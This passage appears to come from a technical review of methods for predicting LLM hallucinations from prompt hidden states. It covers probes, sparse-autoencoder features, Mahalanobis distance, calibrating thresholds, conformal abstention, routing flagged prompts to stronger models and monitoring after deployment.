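The prompts came from more than 700 datasets covering 15 kinds of task. Llama's answers were scored on three automatic measures: word overlap with a reference answer, an entailment model that checks whether one text follows from another, and a score based on questions about the text. An answer counted as sound if it passed the entailment check and was above the median on the other two measures, and as hallucinated if it failed the check and was below both medians. Mixed cases got no label, so the results probably describe only the clear ones. Because the rule uses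 medians, a label also depends on how an answer compares with the others, not just on whether it is false.

The probe's average accuracy was 84.3%. It reached 96% for converting numbers but only 74.2% for dialogue. Ji and colleagues report accuracy and F1 but no AUROC, so their figures can't be compared with most of the others here. Prompting Llama to state whether it could answer was of little use because the output was nearly always "yes". Predicting from the prompt's perplexity, with a cut-off fitted on labelled examples, was 92% accurate for turning data into text but only 50% accurate for translation.

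One of their checks suggests that much of what the probe learned was about the question rather than Llama's own knowledge. When they predicted Llama's hallucinations from the hidden states of another model, Mistral 7B, accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 81.0% for question answering and from 89.0% to 85.4% for summarization. This could be because Mistral lacks some of the same facts as Llama, but it could also be because the probe detects hard kinds of question.

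Ji and colleagues also tested familiarity directly. They asked Llama for details about BBC headlines from 2020, which were probably in its training data, and from 2024, after its release. A probe distinguished the two groups with 80.2% accuracy, although the headlines were similar in length and meaning. Hidden states therefore seem to carry some information about whether a story was in the training data, unless the probe picked up other signs of the year. But the probe was trained on labelled headlines, and a distance score would have to detect familiarity without those labels.

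Miftakhova and Zaytsev use all the prompt's tokens instead of only the last one. Their attention probe learns a vector *q*, which determines how much each token's hidden state *h*<sub>j</sub> counts:

$$\alpha_j=\frac{\exp(q\cdot h_j)}{\sum_k\exp(q\cdot h_k)},\qquad s=\sigma\Big(w\cdot\sum_j\alpha_jh_j+b\Big)$$

The function σ squeezes the result into a risk *s* between 0 and 1. The probe has only about twice as many parameters as a hidden state has dimensions. In the soft-target version, training minimises

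$$-\hat p\log s-(1-\hat p)\log(1-s)$$

where *p̂* is the share of ten sampled answers that were wrong. For a single prompt, this is smallest when *s* = *p̂*, so a prompt with seven wrong answers in ten pulls the output towards 0.7. The labels take a lot of computation. Each probe had 6,000 to 8,456 training prompts, which means generating and checking at least 60,000 answers for each model and dataset.

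The comparison used five models with at most 9 billion parameters each: three Qwen models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 4 E2B. Each prompt contained a question and a passage. SQuAD and Natural Questions require a short answer from the passage, and HotpotQA requires combining several facts. The figures below are AUROCs for identifying wrong answers, averaged over the five models.

| Predictor | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
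|---|---|---|---|
| Length of question and passage | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Linear probe on the average over tokens | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Attention probe, greedy labels | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Attention probe, soft targets | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Attention probe on the response, soft targets | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The averages combine very different results from individual models. With soft targets, the prompt probe's AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.86 on SQuAD, from 0.66 to 0.82 on Natural Questions and from 0.59 to 0.75 on HotpotQA. Qwen3.5-9B had the highest value on all three datasets.

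Many distance scores start from the same average over last-layer tokens as the linear probe, which gave weak results even with thousands of labels. This suggests that averaging discards much of the useful information, at least when a long passage supplies most of the tokens, although Mahalanobis distance isn't linear and could respond to patterns that a linear probe can't. The choice of layer may also explain part of the probe's weak results, since Miftakhova and Zaytsev found that intermediate layers were often the most informative for the attention probe.

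The gain from soft targets is less certain on HotpotQA than on the other two datasets. For two of the five models, the probe trained on greedy labels and the probe trained on soft targets have the same AUROC to four digits, which would be unlikely for probes trained on different labels.

Results on other tests were mixed. The attention probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.93 on yes/no questions from BoolQ. On the harder multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, it was 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B but exactly 0.50 for Qwen2.5-3B. A linear probe reached 0.64 on the smaller model, so the attention probe's training may have failed there.

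In *HALP*, researchers trained probes for eight models that answer questions about images. For each image and question, they extracted three vectors: the average output of the image encoder, the hidden state of the last image token, and the hidden state of the question's last token. Each type of vector had its own probe, a small network with hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. The researchers used 10,000 questions from six benchmarks, and GPT-4 judged the answers. They trained the probes on a random 80% of the data and evaluated them on the rest.

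The vector for the question's last token was the most informative. Its AUROC at the final layer was between 0.90 and 0.93 for seven models and 0.61 for FastVLM-7B. These eight figures average 0.873, although the paper's text gives 0.890. The other two vectors averaged 0.69. In Gemma 3 12B, the last token's AUROC rose from 0.72 in the first layer to 0.92 in the middle layer and 0.93 in the final layer.

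Pooling the domains probably explains part of that 0.873. The average AUROC was below 0.873 within every application domain, and hallucination rates differed widely between domains, so a probe could raise its pooled score by recognising the domain. A random split can also put questions about the same image in both the training and test sets.

### Predicting from concepts in the prompt

Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, first translated hidden states into a longer list of features that people can often interpret. The tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each hidden state *x* from a few directions:

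$$x\approx\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i+b$$

Each direction *d*<sub>i</sub> stands for a possible concept, and *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) ≥ 0 measures how active that concept is. Training penalises both the error in reconstructing *x* and the total activation, so most activations are zero for any given token. The autoencoder itself needs no failure labels.

They then had Gemma 2B-IT summarize 1,006 articles. The rating model HHEM-2.1 scored each summary from 0 (faithful to the article) to 1 (hallucinated). To predict that score from the article alone, they recorded the highest activation of each of 16,384 concepts over the article's tokens.

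With so many more concepts than articles, an ordinary linear regression could fit any set of scores perfectly and predict nothing. Partial least squares avoids this by combining the concepts into a few new variables. If *X* is the table of activations and *y* the list of hallucination scores, both centred, the first variable is

$$t=Xw,\qquad w\propto X^Ty$$

A concept's weight is therefore proportional to how strongly its activation varies with the score. The weights for later variables are calculated the same way, using what the earlier variables leave unexplained. Suresh and colleagues used four variables.

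At layer 11, the prediction explained 27% of the variance in the scores of held-out articles (a correlation of about 0.52). It put summaries on the correct side of the median 73% of the time. At layer 18, it did no better than chance. Maximum activations tend to rise with the number of tokens, and long articles may be harder to summarize, so article length would be a useful baseline.

AUROCs on short-answer benchmarks were lower, from 0.49 to 0.71 depending on the benchmark, the layer and the labelling rule. On TriviaQA, the concept method reached 0.708 at its best layer, and agreement among several responses reached 0.689. The difference is small, since each figure varied by almost 0.03 between test folds, but the concept method didn't need to generate any text. On CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage, the concept method reached at most 0.54, compared with 0.66 for agreement.

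Suresh and colleagues tested whether the concepts affect the output by switching off ten that were important to the prediction. Among the 252 articles with the most hallucinated summaries, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. Some of that drop may be regression to the mean, because they picked these summaries for their high scores and almost any change to the model could have lowered the scores.

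In another of their experiments, they shuffled the words of ordinary texts, and the small model Pythia-160M activated more concepts, an average of 81 extra at layer 9. This number could measure how unfamiliar a prompt is without needing examples labeled as failures. But their hallucination predictor depends on which concepts are active, so it doesn't show that the number of active concepts would predict hallucinations.

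### Trained detectors on new datasets

A probe learns whatever separates good from bad answers in its training data, which may have nothing to do with hallucination elsewhere. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example from RAGTruth, a collection of three tasks with different hallucination rates. Annotators found hallucinations in 86% of the texts Llama 2 7B wrote from structured data, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries.

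Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that predicts a hallucination whenever the task is writing from data. Its AUROC was 0.712, compared with 0.733 to 0.746 for ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses the model's attention and other internal signals during the response. Within single tasks, one version of ReDeEP scored only 0.64 for questions, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for writing from data. A linear probe on the last hidden state perfectly identified the prompts with structured data, which are in JSON format, so any detector that uses hidden states could easily base its predictions on the type of task.

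The rule also can predict hallucinations before generation, because it needs only the prompt. It did better than the attention probe on the prompt, which Miftakhova and Zaytsev report scored 0.56 on RAGTruth with the same model. The two studies may have split the data differently, however.

Dubanowska and colleagues then trained their own detectors on hidden states from the prompt and the response. On RAGTruth, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.795 overall and 0.64 to 0.69 within tasks. When they applied it to SQuAD without retraining, the AUROC fell to 0.514. The other detectors they transferred this way had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55.

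Ji and colleagues found a similar weakness in their prompt probe. After training on question answering, it was 73% accurate on unfamiliar question-answering datasets and 65% accurate on translation. A probe trained on translation was only 37.5% accurate on question answering. Within a task, their results are more encouraging than the RAGTruth results, since the question-answering probe also reached 79% on a separate hallucination dataset.

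### Whether a label-free distance avoids this

A distance score isn't trained on labels, so it can't learn a shortcut from them, but the choice of reference set can introduce one. Suppose distance perfectly separates RAGTruth's data-writing prompts from the others and captures no other difference between prompts. If the reference set consists of questions and articles to summarize, the data-writing prompts all get high scores and distance has the same AUROC as the simple rule, 0.71. If the reference set consists of data-writing prompts, the order reverses and the AUROC is 0.29, even though the model and its answers are the same.

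Unsupervised methods also have settings that may suit only one dataset. ReDeEP doesn't train a classifier, but it has parameters to tune. For Llama 3 8B on the Dolly dataset, its AUROC was 0.62 with parameters tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with parameters tuned on RAGTruth. Similarly, a distance score could do worse on a new dataset if its layer, token rule and number of neighbours were chosen on another.

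Distance has an advantage over a trained probe when the traffic changes. The developer can add new prompts to the reference set without judging any answers. The change is also easier to notice, because most new prompts will score higher than the held-out ordinary ones, whereas a probe may keep producing plausible risk estimates. But the developer still needs labelled answers to test whether distance predicts hallucinations after the update.

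### Distances computed from the response

Several recent methods detect hallucinations using Mahalanobis distance or a similar measure, and some do well. But they all measure the response, and most also use examples of good or bad answers.

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, compute a distance for every generated token. Their reference set contains the hidden states of tokens from answers that the model got right. If the mean and covariance of those states at layer *l* are *μ*<sub>l</sub> and Σ<sub>l</sub>, the score of a response with *N* tokens is

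$$U_l=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_{l,i}-\mu_l)^T\,\Sigma_l^{-1}\,(h_{l,i}-\mu_l)$$

Averaging the distances keeps information that averaging the vectors first would lose, because unusual tokens can't cancel each other out. The method computes *U*<sub>l</sub> for every layer, reduces the results to ten combinations, and trains a linear regression on them to predict the quality of the response. One version uses relative Mahalanobis distance, and another adds the probability the model assigned to the whole response.

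The table shows the PRR for Llama 3.1 8B with relative distances. A PRR of 0 corresponds to random abstention and 1 to a perfect ordering. GSM8k contains math word problems, SciQ contains science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Test | Probability alone | Distances alone | Both | Both, trained on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 | – |
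| GSM8k | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 | – |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 | 0.681 |
| SciQ | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.542 | 0.598 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 | 0.122 |

The distances helped most on GSM8k and MMLU. On TriviaQA, the strong combined result came almost entirely from the response's probability. Training on other datasets reduced the combination's performance little or not at all on SciQ, but on TruthfulQA the combination fell well below probability alone. The performance of SAPLMA, a trained classifier of hidden states, dropped more, with its PRR on MMLU falling from 0.481 to −0.097.

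These results don't show that prompt distance works, because the method relies on the generated tokens, on labels of correct answers, and on a regression trained to predict quality. In the regression, a large distance in some layer can predict a good answer, which contradicts the theory behind prompt distance. When Vazhentsev and colleagues used a simpler distance, computed from a single vector for the whole sequence and without a regression, the PRR was close to zero or negative in most cases. It was useful only on GSM8k, where it was no better than the response's probability.

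This agrees with the comparison of 46 uncertainty scores that Agnimo and colleagues published in May 2026, in which both kinds of Mahalanobis distance were usually among the worst. Both studies used the LM-Polygraph software, so they aren't fully independent. Both also scored responses rather than prompts, so their poor results for simple distances don't show how well prompt distance would work.

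Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, compare a response with two groups instead of one. Their method, PALE, asks a language model such as GPT-4o to write a truthful answer and a hallucinated answer to each of many questions. It passes every question and answer through the model under study, fits a Gaussian to each group using the five main directions of variation, and computes

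$$\delta=D_{\text{hal}}-D_{\text{true}}$$

Here *D*<sub>hal</sub> and *D*<sub>true</sub> are the Mahalanobis distances to the hallucinated and truthful groups. If they are 9 and 4, δ is 5 and the response lies closer to the truthful group. A high δ should therefore indicate a truthful answer, but Li and colleagues describe it as a sign of hallucination. It is worth checking the direction before using the formula.

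PALE reportedly beat a competitive baseline by 6.55%. Comparing two groups is sounder in principle than measuring distance from ordinary examples alone, because it uses information about what bad answers look like. But the method would need different data to work on prompts. Every question appears in both groups, so vectors computed from the questions alone would give the two groups the same mean and covariance, and δ would be 0 for every prompt.

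Liu and colleagues' 2026 detector measures distance to the output layer's decision boundaries instead of to examples. The output layer gives token *i* a score of *w*<sub>i</sub>·*h* + *b*<sub>i</sub>, and the highest score marks the most probable next token. The boundary between the leading token *i* and another token *j* is the set of hidden states where their scores are equal. The distance from *h* to that boundary is

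$$\frac{(w_i-w_j)\cdot h+b_i-b_j}{\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert}$$

If the scores differ by 2 and the vectors *w*<sub>i</sub> and *w*<sub>j</sub> are 4 apart, the distance is 0.5. A hidden state close to many boundaries could easily have led to a different token, which may mean the model was guessing. This detector reached an AUROC of 0.661 on CSQA.

That distance roughly measures the model's confidence in the next token, and it can disagree completely with the distance to known prompts. A request to repeat a string of random letters is very unlike ordinary prompts, but the model may assign nearly all its probability to one next letter. A question about an obscure person's birthday looks ordinary, but the model may spread its probability almost evenly over several possible first digits of the answer.

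### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared prompt distance with a trained probe on the same prompts, using labels for hallucination. Ren and colleagues compared input distance with perplexity on the same summaries and translations, but the classifier they trained predicted where an input came from, not whether the output was bad. Du compared distance with self-consistency and refusal words, using labels for whether a question had an answer. Saghir compared distance with a trained classifier, but on hate speech and toxic chat.

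Figures from separate studies can't replace a direct comparison, because the tasks differ. Du's AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.84 for mathematics are about as high as those of the attention probe on SQuAD, but Du's method was tested on recognising impossible questions, while the probe was tested on predicting wrong answers to questions that came with a passage.

A direct comparison of distance scores with the probe would be easy to add to the experiments by Miftakhova and Zaytsev. The training prompts that a model answered correctly ten times out of ten could form the reference set, and the distance scores could use the same hidden states and test prompts as the probe. Researchers could then retrain the probe with fewer and fewer labels. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that 200 to 500 training examples gave results only slightly worse than 2,000 to 5,000 on most of their datasets. If a prompt probe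 needs equally few, distance would save less labeling than it seems to, since a developer has to judge a few hundred answers anyway to find out whether the distance score works.

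## Setting a threshold and acting on a flag

A distance score only ranks prompts, so a developer has to choose the distance above which the system flags a prompt and decide what the system does with flagged prompts. The developer can set the threshold using only the distances of ordinary prompts, or using answers that someone has checked for hallucinations.

### A threshold from reference distances

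Suppose a developer wants to flag 5% of familiar prompts and holds back 199 reference prompts, which are not used to compute the centroid or the covariance. The threshold is then the 190th smallest of the 199 distances. If a new prompt comes from the same source, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the ten largest, which happens 5% of the time.

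That 5% is an average over all the sets of prompts the developer might have held back. With one set of 199, the true rate is usually between about 2% and 8%. With 1,999 prompts, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%.

This method needs no judged answers, so it can't control how many hallucinations the system catches. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) shows how widely that number can vary. The paper set thresholds using prompts for which at least 18 of 20 sampled answers had passed an automatic check, and allowed 10% false alarms. On TriviaQA with Llama 2 13B, a score based on word overlap among the sampled answers caught 30% of the hallucination-prone prompts, while a combination of four scores caught 86%. None of these scores measured prompt distance, but with distance too, the quantile fixes only the false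 alarm rate, and the share of hallucinations caught depends on how good the score is.

### How many flags are right

Even a good score can produce mostly false flags, because most prompts don't lead to hallucinations. Suppose 1,000 out of 10,000 prompts would lead to one. A threshold that flags 60% of those and 15% of the other 9,000 gives 600 correct flags and 1,350 false ones, so only 31% of the flags are correct.

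This is roughly what an AUROC of 0.82 allows. If the scores of both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\left(\frac{z_{0.60}+z_{0.85}}{\sqrt2}\right)=\Phi\left(\frac{0.25+1.04}{\sqrt2}\right)\approx0.82$$

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*, and *z*<sub>q</sub> is the point with a share *q* below it. With an AUROC of 0.65, a threshold that flags 15% of the sound prompts would catch 31% of the hallucinations, and 19% of its flags would be right, compared with 10% if prompts were flagged at random.

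The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common hallucinations are. If only 100 of the 10,000 prompts would cause a hallucination, the original threshold would give 60 correct flags and 1,485 false ones, so about 4% of the flags would be correct.

### A threshold from labelled answers

A developer with at least a few hundred judged answers can choose a threshold based on its consequences. The table shows four possible thresholds for the score with an AUROC of 0.82.

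| Sound prompts flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Misses | Flags that are right | Hallucination rate among unflagged prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | – | 10.0% |
| 3% | 277 | 270 | 723 | 51% | 7.6% |
| 15% | 600 | 1,350 | 400 | 31% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 778 | 2,700 | 222 | 22% | 3.4% |

To keep the hallucination rate among unflagged prompts at or below 5%, the developer would set a threshold that flags 15% of the sound prompts. A higher threshold would miss too many hallucinations, and a lower one would flag more sound prompts than necessary.

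The other approach is to weight the two kinds of mistake and choose the option with the lowest total. If a miss counts five times as much as a false flag, the 15% option is the best of the four, at 1,350 + 5 × 400 = 3,350. The 3% option totals 3,885, the 30% option 3,810, and never flagging 5,000. If a miss counts 20 times as much, the 30% option has the lowest total. If the two mistakes count equally, flagging barely helps, with a total of 993 for the 3% option against 1,000 for never flagging.

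The same reasoning gives a rule for a single prompt. If its risk of hallucination is *p*, a false flag costs *F* and a miss costs *M*, then flagging has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F* and not flagging has an expected cost of *pM*. The system should flag the prompt when

$$p>\frac{F}{F+M}$$

With *M* = 5*F*, that means a risk above 17%. To apply the rule, the developer has to convert distances into risks. Isotonic regression does this by fitting the labelled prompts with a curve along which the estimated risk never falls as distance grows, so it's only suitable if larger distances go with more hallucinations.

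Delay can have a price too. Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HARISSA*, choose thresholds for small models on local hardware by minimising

$$P(\text{wrong answer delivered})+\lambda\cdot\text{average delay}+\mu\cdot P(\text{question passed to a person})$$

For a single model on one device, the chosen λ makes ten seconds of delay count as much as losing one percentage point of accuracy. A different value of λ would give different thresholds, even with the same model and questions.

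### Conformal calibration

The quantile rule is a simple case of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use the ranking of past scores to guarantee how often a decision will occur. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction to decide when a model should abstain. Its calibration has five steps.

1. Collect *n* prompts with known answers from the traffic that the system will receive. Keep them apart from the data used to build the score.
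2. Have the model answer each prompt, and record the uncertainty score and whether the answer is correct.
3. Choose the share of prompts, 1 − α, that the system should answer.
4. Multiply 1 − α by *n* + 1 and round up to get a rank. The threshold τ is the calibration score with that rank, counting from the smallest.
5. Answer a new prompt if its score is at most τ, and abstain otherwise.

The system then answers a new prompt with probability between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1). Like the quantile rule, this participation guarantee needs no labels and holds however poorly the score predicts hallucinations.

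Xu and colleagues also derive a bound on correctness. Suppose that *c* of the *n* calibration answers are correct and that *k* of those have scores of at most τ. A new prompt that the model would answer correctly passes the threshold with a probability of at least 1 − β = *k*/(*c* + 1). Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{answered})\ \ge\ \frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}}\cdot\frac{c}{n}$$

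For example, a system that should answer half of its prompts might have 999 calibration prompts and answer 599 of them correctly. The threshold is then the 500th smallest score. If 420 of the correct answers pass it, 1 − β is 0.70 and the bound is 0.84, compared with an accuracy of 0.60 without abstention. If the score were unrelated to correctness, about half of the correct answers would pass, and the bound would stay near 0.60.

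The correctness bound is less certain than the participation guarantee because the derivation uses *c*/*n*, an estimate, as the exact probability that a new answer is correct. With 599 correct answers out of 999, the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 57% to 63%, so a careful developer would use the lower figure.

Xu and colleagues compute their score from the generated response, not from prompt distance, so the system has to generate a response before it can decide whether to abstain. For each token, they measure how much the model's feed-forward blocks, which store much of its factual knowledge, change the hidden state, how far the state rotates, and how closely it aligns with the average states for correct and incorrect answers. They then compute the Mahalanobis distances from these measurements to those of correct and incorrect answers, and a trained calibrator combines the distances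 with the model's confidence in the token. Under this scheme, when the models didn't abstain, 75% of their answers were correct on average over six datasets. A developer could use prompt distance in step 2 instead and keep the participation guarantee, but the gain in correctness would depend on how well distance ranks the prompts.

All of this requires exchangeability, which means that the calibration prompts and the new prompt would be equally likely to arrive in any order. A change in traffic breaks that condition. Suppose the developer calibrates the threshold so that the system abstains on 5% of English questions, and then a fifth of the traffic switches to French. If every French question exceeds the threshold, the system abstains on 24% of all questions. Abstaining too rarely is harder to notice. If users start asking about obscure people in the same wording as before, the abstention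 rate may stay at 5% while accuracy falls well below the bound. Recalibrating on recent prompts restores the guarantee only until the traffic changes again.

### What to do with a flagged prompt

If a prompt that leads to a hallucination isn't flagged, the model answers it as usual and the hallucination reaches the user. A miss is therefore equally bad whichever action the developer has chosen for flagged prompts. The actions differ in how bad a false flag is and in how reliably they prevent the hallucination after a correct flag.

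| Action | Cost of a false flag | What can go wrong after a correct flag |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | The user loses a good answer | The user still has no answer |
| Ask for clarification | The user has to write another message | The model may not know the answer to the clearer question either |
| Retrieve documents | A search, a longer prompt, and perhaps misleading text | The documents may lack the answer, or the model may misread them |
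| Send to a stronger model | A higher price, more delay, and perhaps a worse answer | The stronger model may hallucinate too |
| Check the answer afterwards | The cost of the check, which may reject a good answer | The check may pass the hallucination |

Abstaining prevents every hallucination that the system flags, but in the example with 10,000 prompts it would also withhold 1,350 good answers. Abstaining makes sense where a wrong answer does serious harm. Asking for clarification has a smaller downside and suits questions that are vague or have a doubtful premise. It doesn't suit a clear question about someone's birthday, because the user has nothing to clarify.

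Retrieval can supply knowledge the model lacks, but the added documents change the prompt and therefore its hidden states. A question followed by three pages of text may lie far from a reference set of bare questions even if the text contains the answer. To score the expanded prompt, the developer needs a new threshold and a new reference set of prompts with retrieved documents in the same format. It is simpler to use distance only to decide whether to search, and then check the answer against the documents. The check is useful because models can get an answer wrong even when the prompt contains accurate data. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes HaluGate, a detector for such cases that runs only under certain conditions and checks the response token by token for unsupported claims before the user sees it.

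Checking only flagged prompts can save a lot of work. Suppose a check catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly rejects 10% of sound answers, regardless of the prompt's distance. Checking the 1,950 flagged prompts would stop 480 hallucinations and reject 135 sound answers, while checking all 10,000 would stop 800 and reject 900. Using the prompt score cuts the number of checks by about 80% and wrongly rejected answers by 85%, but 520 hallucinations reach users instead of 200.

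### Sending flagged prompts to a stronger model

*HALT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that works this way but uses a trained probe rather than a distance. The probe is a small network that takes the hidden states of the question's tokens from a middle layer. It was trained on answers that GPT-4o had marked as correct or incorrect. The default model starts writing while the probe runs. If the predicted risk is low, the user gets that reply. Otherwise the system passes the question to a stronger model or another slower method, with an added delay shorter than the time to generate one token.

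They found that rejecting the fifth of TriviaQA questions with the lowest confidence raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the rest from 85.7% to 91.6%, and rejecting two-fifths raised it to 95.6%. When rejecting a fifth, the probe removed, out of every 100 questions, 7.6 of the 14.3 that the model got wrong and 12.4 that it got right. So it caught 53% of the errors, and 38% of its flags were correct, which is close to the 10,000-prompt example.

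However, these figures are inconsistent with the 56.7% accuracy that the paper gives elsewhere for the same model on the same dataset. If accuracy started at 56.7%, even a perfect probe could raise it only to 71% by rejecting a fifth of the questions, so the two accuracies must come from different questions or labels. Bhatnagar and colleagues also don't report testing the whole router with a stronger model. In the January 2026 version, the sentence about how much the router improves correctness has "xxx" in place of a number.

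Such a test matters because a stronger model can replace correct answers with wrong ones. *ReLope* (2026) compares routers that send questions about images from a small Qwen model to GPT-4.1, and finds that, for this reason, the router with the best AUROC doesn't always give the best overall accuracy. Suppose the stronger model correctly answers half of the 600 correctly flagged prompts and gets 5% of the 1,350 falsely flagged ones wrong. It fixes 300 answers and makes about 68 correct ones wrong, a net gain of about 232. If it gets 20% of the falsely flagged ones wrong, it loses 270 correct answers, and the net gain falls to 30.

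A false flag also wastes computation. In the router that *IntroLM* (2026) proposes, the small model processes the prompt and produces a confidence score. The small model can then continue from the states it has already computed, but if the system escalates the prompt, the larger model has to process it from the beginning.

Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) tested a method closer to prompt distance in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*. For each new prompt, their simplest router finds the 100 nearest training prompts and picks the model with the best score on them after a penalty for cost. They tested it on kinds of task absent from the training prompts. When an embedding model chose the neighbours by similarity of meaning, the router did no better than always using the best single model. Choosing neighbours by the last token's hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B raised the average score after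 costs from 0.662 to 0.701 on one benchmark and from 0.753 to 0.773 on another. One reason is that these neighbours more often had the same answer format as the new prompt, such as multiple choice.

But when Torti and colleagues ignored cost, no router beat the best single model on these unfamiliar tasks. The routers saved money by using cheaper models where they were good enough, but couldn't reliably find the questions that the best model would get wrong and another would get right. A developer who can afford to send every prompt to the best model may therefore gain no accuracy by routing.

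Alkiek and colleagues use a probe on the prompt to skip models that are likely to fail, and another on the answer to decide whether to deliver it, try a larger model or defer to a person. With four sizes of Qwen 3.5 on one server and deferral switched off, this policy answered 81.8% of medical exam questions in MedQA correctly, in an average of 11.6 seconds. Two earlier methods, which score only the generated answer, reached just under 70% in about the same time. On MedMCQA, another medical test, the policy was faster but only half a percentage point more accurate. The models had extra training to make their hidden states predict correctness, so the results don't apply to a post-hoc distance score.

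### Monitoring and refitting

After launch, the flag rate is the easiest metric to monitor because it needs no labels. If a system flags 19.5% of 10,000 prompts a day and the prompts are independent, chance moves that rate by less than one percentage point on most days. A jump to 25% means that the traffic or the software has changed, but not necessarily that the model has become less accurate.

The error rate among unflagged prompts shows what the system is missing. To measure it, someone has to judge a random sample of the answers to those prompts. If the true rate is 5%, a sample of 400 usually gives an estimate within about two percentage points of it. A developer who checks only the flag rate won't notice a rise in errors on questions that look familiar.

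To find out how many flags are wrong, the developer also has to generate and judge answers for a random sample of flagged prompts, including those the system declined to answer. Otherwise, the system could refuse many easy questions without the developer noticing.

After a change to the model, the system prompt or the chat template, the developer has to refit the distance score and recalibrate the threshold before turning the flag back on. If the threshold was set using labelled answers, someone has to label new ones.

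Some changes, such as raising the sampling temperature, affect the model's answers but not the prompt vectors. The distances and the flag rate stay the same, but the model may hallucinate more or less often. A quantile threshold would still flag the same share of familiar prompts, but a threshold based on error rates or costs would need new labels.
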